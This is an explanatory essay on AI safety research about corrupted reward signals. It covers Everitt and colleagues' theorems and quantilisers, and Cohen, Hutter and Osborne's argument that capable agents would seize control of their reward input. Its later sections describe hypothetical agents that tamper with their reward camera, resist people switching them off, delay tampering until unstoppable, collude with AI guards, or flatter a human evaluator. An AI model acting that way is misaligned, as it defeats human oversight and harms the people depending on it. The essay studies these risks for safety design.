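The worst-case regret of π is its largest regret over a class of environments the agent might be in. Dividing this by t gives the average regret per step, where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible.

### If any distortion is possible

The first result is a no-free-lunch theorem. If the class contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function, with rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the highest worst-case regret of any policy.

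The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

1. Replace the true reward x of every state with 1 - x.
2. Adjust the corruption function to cancel the change, so that it sends 1 - x to whatever reward it used to send x to.
3. The agent observes exactly the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both.
4. At every step its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. Whatever it gains in one, it misses in the other.

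A robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes. In one possible world, the shower is truly worth 0 and baking 1. In another, these values are swapped. If the robot spends a share x of its time in the shower, its average regret is x in the first world and 1 - x in the second. Always doing the same thing risks a regret of 1. Splitting its time equally guarantees a regret of 1/2, and no plan can guarantee less.

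This isn't surprising, as Everitt and colleagues say. If any distortion is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. The theorem is useful mainly because it forces a designer to specify the connection.

### The agent that treats reward as evidence

They therefore make two sets of assumptions. The first limits the corruption by assuming that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. The safe states might be those where the robot is back in the laboratory that built it.

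The other set makes the environment easy. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can't get trapped, and it can stay in any state. High rewards are also common. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them, for example, have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because the two are far apart in the shower, boat and hijacked-channel examples.

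They then compare two Bayesian agents that correctly update their beliefs about which environment they are in. The RL agent maximises the expected observed reward. The CR agent maximises the expected *true* reward and uses what it observes only as evidence. The CR agent is very close to the joint-model agent that Everitt and Hutter thought would probably solve the wireheading problem, but it knows only that some states may distort the reward, not how each state does so.

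Even under all these assumptions, for any n ≥ q > 1 there are classes of environments with n risky states in which both agents have an average regret of 1 - 1/n. With ten risky states the regret is 0.9, and with a thousand it is 0.999.

A robot in a house with ten rooms illustrates the proof. The robot can go straight to any room and stay there. The observed rewards rise in steps of 0.1, from 0.1 in the garage to 1 in the shower, and may be corrupt in up to two rooms. The CR agent tries every room and then settles in the one with the highest expected true reward given everything it has seen. Suppose this is the shower.

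In another possible world, the shower is truly worth 0.1 and the garage is truly worth 1. Only two rooms are corrupt, and the true rewards still run from 0.1 to 1, so this world satisfies every assumption. The robot sees the same ten numbers in both worlds and goes to the shower in both. In the second world, it earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1.

Being suspicious of a perfect score doesn't help. If the robot distrusts the shower and prefers the bedroom, which reads 0.9, there is a world in which the bedroom is the corrupt room. If it prefers the room with the lowest reading, it does badly even in a world without corruption, because that room is then the worst one. The proof works for any prior that leaves the agent with a single favourite room. Some very uniform priors don't, but Everitt and colleagues note that almost all do.

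The CR agent has no motive to deceive itself. It conserves expected evidence, and its prior includes the world it is actually in. But its only evidence about the shower comes from standing in it, and another million steps there would produce the same reading.

How much this matters depends on how seriously one takes the worst case. Suppose the robot gives the bad world a probability of 5% and otherwise trusts its readings. The shower's expected value is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955, so going there is sensible. If corrupt rooms are that rare among rooms with high readings, the robot will do well on average. The theorem gives no reason to expect a regret of 0.9 in a typical house, but it does show that treating reward as evidence doesn't protect the agent from corruption in every possible location. A designer who relies on a good prior therefore needs to know something about where sensors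 fail.

### Cross-checking with decoupled data

A natural way to check the shower's reward is to ask someone in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues model this by giving the agent, in each state s, a possibly blank report about the reward of a randomly chosen state s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every report is blank unless s′ = s.

The assumption about corruption is now that a corrupt state can garble reports about any state, but that at most q risky states do this, and that reports received in safe states are always correct.

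A small example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either observation could be false, so the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). The learner can exclude only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. With decoupled data, the learner receives a report on both states' rewards from each state. If both reports are (0, 1), any other true rewards would require both states to be corrupt, so the learner knows the true rewards are (0, 1).

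If the two states had given different reports, this learner could not have told which was corrupt. To guarantee that the agent can learn the true reward, it must be able to get reports on every state s′ either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. If q is 2, five states are enough, because at least three of them give the true reward and form a majority. With four, two corrupt states might give the same false report and produce a tie.

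Under this condition, Everitt and colleagues prove that some policy learns the true reward function in a finite expected time, and that the average regret of the CR agent falls to zero. Their bound on the learning time is

4D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³,

where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states, and D is the diameter, the expected time it takes to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. For the ten-room house, with ten actions and a diameter of 1, that is 400,000 steps. This is a generous upper limit for a robot that wanders at random, and one with a better plan would need far fewer.

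They apply the condition to several ways of learning values:

| Method | Where the evidence about a state comes from | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only that state | Only if nothing is corrupt |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | A person's actions in nearby states | Often not |
| Learning values from stories | Any state where the agent can hear a story | Plausibly, through many observers |
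| Semi-supervised reinforcement learning | Occasional careful evaluations by a person | Plausibly, if they reach the agent in a safe state |

They expect an agent that combines several of these sources to be safest. People similarly learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents.

The counting argument assumes that errors are tied to places. Sensory faults often are, so a sensor that is unreliable in the shower may be reliable in the kitchen. But if a supervisor wrongly believes that the shower is good for the robot, the robot will receive the same mistaken report in every room, and the majority vote will confirm it. Everitt and colleagues say that handling systematic misjudgements like this probably requires different assumptions. A faulty receiver inside the robot would be just as bad, because it moves with the robot and so makes every room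 corrupt.

The theorem does not cover an agent whose actions can change the corruption function, as when it builds a delusion box around itself, or an agent whose signal about where it is can also be corrupt. The paper lists both cases among its open questions.

### A cooperative agent that misreads its human

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and an agent act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the person knows. The agent infers the function from the person's actions. Everitt and colleagues report that safety researchers disagreed, in conversation, about whether such an agent could be misled by a corrupt signal. Some thought it couldn't, since it uses its observations only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt them. Others thought it was as vulnerable as any reinforcement learner.

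The counterexample has two states, pictured here as a left room and a right room. The agent is a robot that can go to either room or wait. If it waits in the right room, a person can nudge it left or right. Nudges have no effect in the left room. In the right room, the robot's camera may have a fault that makes every nudge look like a nudge to the right.

After waiting in the right room many times, the robot has always seen the person nudge it right, and about half the time it has ended up in the left room anyway. Two hypotheses explain this:

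| | The camera is faulty | The camera works |
|---|---|---|
| Room the person prefers | Left | Right |
| What the person really does | Nudges left | Nudges right |
| What the robot sees | A nudge to the right | A nudge to the right |
| How well nudging works | A left nudge moves the robot half the time | A right nudge keeps the robot in place half the time |
| Chance of ending up in the left room | 1/2 | 1/2 |

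Both hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the same observations, so the robot can't tell them apart by waiting longer. If it starts out 90% sure that its camera works, it will stay 90% sure. It goes to the right room and stays there, which is the worst thing it could do if the camera is faulty.

The example fails the cross-checking condition because the left room, where the camera is fine, provides no evidence about what the person wants.

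However, Everitt and colleagues had to work much harder to construct this example than the one for an ordinary reinforcement learner, and they concede that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable for that reason. The example works only if the two chances of 1/2 match exactly. If a left nudge moved the robot four times out of five, the robot could find out which hypothesis was true by counting how often it ended up in the left room. Unlike a bare reward number, a person's actions have consequences that the robot can observe. The example therefore shows that CIRL agents are not immune, but it reveals little about how often a real one would be misled.

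### Picking at random among good states

If the agent can't cross-check, Everitt and colleagues suggest making it search less hard for the best state through quantilisation, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilising agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one of them uniformly at random and stays there.

Suppose the list has L states. At most q of them are corrupt, and at worst those are worth 0. The others are worth at least δ. The expected true reward is therefore at least δ(1 - q/L), and since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, the average regret is at most

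1 - δ(1 - q/L).

A high threshold makes the honest states on the list better but the list shorter, so a corrupt state is more likely to come up. In an easy environment with |S| states, all of them risky, L is at least (1 - δ)|S|. The best threshold is then δ = 1 - √(q/|S|), and the regret is at most

1 - (1 - √(q/|S|))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt this is about 0.06, and if 4% are corrupt it is 0.36.

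In the ten-room house with q = 2, the best threshold is about 0.55. Five rooms are on the list, with observed rewards from 0.6 to 1. In the bad world, where the shower is really worth 0.1, a random choice among them earns (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.1)/5 = 0.62 on average, while the agent that goes to the shower earns 0.1. The drawback of choosing randomly is that when nothing is wrong, the robot averages 0.8 instead of 1.

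Picking at random helps the agent because a maximiser tends to choose states whose observed reward is too high. If corrupt states were scattered at random, picking at random would gain the agent nothing. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, noting that observed reward can remain a decent measure as long as the agent doesn't optimise it too hard.

More familiar kinds of randomness don't give the same protection. For example, an agent might have only one action that leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1, and a hundred that lead to a corrupt state. If it usually takes the apparently best action and occasionally a random one, it will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, because the apparently best action leads there and a random one almost always does. A quantiliser with a threshold of 1/2 or less chooses randomly between the two states rather than among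 the actions, so it has an even chance of choosing the honest one.

The method is harder to apply when agents have to move around to earn reward, as most do. A hundred different policies might all get their reward from the same corrupt state, so choosing at random among good policies is not enough. The general version is therefore based on which states a policy's reward comes from. Suppose a policy patrols a loop of four rooms, spending a quarter of its time in each, and two of the rooms have an observed reward of 1 and the others 0. Each of the two contributes 1/4 per step, so together they support the policy at δ = 1/2. The agent collects sets of supporting states that don't overlap, picks a state at random from all of them, and follows the policy that state supports.

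The bound has the same form as before, but an agent that spends most of its time travelling may find supporting sets only for a δ close to 0, which makes the guarantee very weak. The agent also has to evaluate every stationary policy first. Everitt and colleagues say this version is for theoretical purposes only.

They also speculate about how a quantiliser would do in their own examples. In the boat race, going in circles scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so a quantiliser could give up about that much observed reward and choose from a large range of winning policies. Deliberate wireheading might bring far more reward than honest work, but it may also take a precise and unusual sequence of actions, so a random choice would rarely produce it.

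This depends on corrupt options being rare on the list, but the number of corrupt states depends on how the designer divides up the world. If the designer describes the shower by its water temperature as well as its location, one corrupt state becomes twenty. The problem is worse for a robot that has broken its own sensor, because every state it can reach with the broken sensor is corrupt.

### Results on a small grid

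Everitt and colleagues tested these agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and every other tile was worth 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward. The last row, which is not from the paper, gives what an agent would earn if it picked at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile and stayed there.

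| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Random choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning had a high average observed reward, about 0.92, in all three settings while spending almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Softmax Q-learning, which favours actions that look better but doesn't always choose the one that looks best, did only slightly better. The quantilisers' results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.42 to 0.45 in the setting with two goal tiles, as one would expect of agents that pick one tile and stay there.

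The figures for two and four goal tiles are close to the calculated ones, but those for one goal tile are harder to understand. Only the goal and the corrupt tile have observed rewards above 0.1, so by the definition all three thresholds should produce the same list of two tiles and an average of about 0.45. Two of the three results are far below that, and the paper gives no reason. The regret bound of 0.36 doesn't apply to this grid because most tiles have low rewards, which breaks the assumption that good states are common.

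Neither version of Q-learning treats reward as evidence, so the experiment illustrates what happens to ordinary learners. Only the proof supports the claim about the CR agent.

### A camera pointed at a number

In all of these models, the fault exists before the agent acts. In "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward", published in *AI Magazine* in 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable agent would look for the gap between the reward and its source. The University of Oxford announced the article in *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, and Cohen explains the argument in a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

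He starts by assuming away the difficulty of measuring what people want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number from the picture and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

Two models explain the rewards it has received so far. In the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, these two numbers have always been the same, so no past observation favours either model. Cohen's conclusion then depends on six assumptions:

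1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth having.
3. It doesn't consider the distal model far more likely than the proximal one from the start.
4. Testing the two models is cheap.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some sequence of them would give it lasting control over its reward.
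6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent runs a test, such as holding up to the camera a sheet of paper with a different number from the one on the box. The reward then matches the number on the paper rather than the one on the box, which contradicts the distal model. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

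Under the last two assumptions, a corrupted measurement leads to disaster. The agent can always make its control slightly more secure, and people who want to switch it off are one threat to that control. A popular version of the argument on The Decoder adds asteroids and cosmic rays as threats, and concludes that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

Whether the agent tests the proximal model depends on its horizon, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step under both models, and controlling the camera would earn 1 per step if the proximal model is true. The agent gives that model a probability of 0.1 and gives up one step's reward to test it. After the test, it can expect 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 per step. Over T steps, it expects 0.64(T - 1) if it tests and 0.6T if it doesn't, so it tests if T is more than 16.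 If the proximal model has a probability of only 0.01, it tests if T is more than 151. An agent that plans for millions of steps will test even a very unlikely proximal model.

### What the paper in front of the camera proves

Cohen uses "reward" for any observation that an algorithm treats as evidence about its goal, so he means the argument to apply to value learners too. This extension is less well supported than the rest of his argument.

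The test refutes the distal model only if that model predicts the reward that *arrives*. A value learner could instead explain the reading by supposing that its goal is still the number on the box and that the paper has corrupted the channel. This explanation, under which a high signal is now false, predicts exactly the same observations as the one under which a high signal is what the agent should want. No further test with the paper can therefore decide between them, and the no-free-lunch theorem holds for the same reason.

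The agent's conclusion therefore depends on which explanations its designer allowed and how likely each was at the start. If the candidates include utility functions that assign high utility to corruption, the test can lead the agent to favour them. If all the candidates depend only on the world outside the sensor, the agent learns about its camera and keeps its goal. Cohen's argument is strongest against agents that learn what reward is from scratch, with no built-in model of a channel that can fail.

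### Objections to the premises

Cohen gives a case where the third assumption fails. For an agent that only plays chess, "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth, a computer and a program that scores the game, so the agent would have no reason to use moves to test the complicated one. But an agent that already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras to do its job can represent the proximal model with little added complexity.

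One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggests teaching the agent the difference. During training, someone would hold paper in front of the camera and press a button that means "this reward is wrong". Cohen replies that these lessons would also fit a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Enough such lessons might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would never consider it. Cohen has no proof that the approach fails, and he would like to see people investigate this possibility.

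The objection that a trained agent need not care about reward applies here too. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games. The agent can't know in advance what counts as success in the next game, so it has to learn this from something it observes, such as the score, and it may be able to interfere with whatever it observes. This is a good reply for agents that must pick up new goals as they work, but a weaker one for an agent that learned one fixed task in training and never needs to consult a score again. Cohen accepts that such an agent could do well on narrow tasks.

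Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most of them don't pursue that as a goal. Cohen thinks this apparent counterexample is a poor guide to trained agents, because evolution is slow and can act only on what really happens. For example, it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can simulate such situations and correct the agent's behaviour before they occur.

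He is also sceptical about using other AI systems as guards. If the guards would take control of their own rewards given the chance, a more capable agent could offer to arrange this for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

An agent would not necessarily give warning by tampering on a small scale first. People would switch off an agent they caught covering its camera, so an agent with a long horizon would do better to wait until nobody could stop it. If that is right, the absence of visible tampering is weak evidence that an agent accepts the distal model, and the argument is hard to test by experiment. Cohen says the level of capability he has in mind could be as much as 80 years away, though he doesn't think this particularly likely.

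### Agents that would not run the test

Cohen treats each of his assumptions as something a designer could try to make false. A short horizon makes the fourth false, because a test then uses up too much of the time the agent cares about. In the example above, an agent that plans only five steps ahead values testing at 0.64 × 4 = 2.56 and honest work at 3, so it keeps working. But the time limit has to be secure, because an agent that maximises its reward over the next hour might break the clock that ends the hour.

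One version seals the agent in a room with the person who gives it reward. The agent can only display text, and it maximizes only the reward it gets before the door opens. It could still deceive or flatter that person to get a better score, but it would gain nothing by persuading them to do something for it after they leave. Other people can benefit only from what that person understands and takes out of the room.

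Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent, which keeps every model that fits its observations reasonably well and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. Suppose it still keeps both the distal and proximal models. Controlling the camera would earn a reward of 1 per step under the proximal model, but might earn 0 under the distal model because the agent would no longer be doing anything useful. The agent values this plan at 0 and honest work at 0.6, so it chooses honest work. It doesn't run the test either, since a test only wastes a step under the distal model.

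The agent is just as cautious about any other plan unlike what it has seen before, because some model on the list will predict that the plan goes badly. This caution is intended to stop the agent from seizing the camera, but it will also make the agent reject new plans that would have helped.
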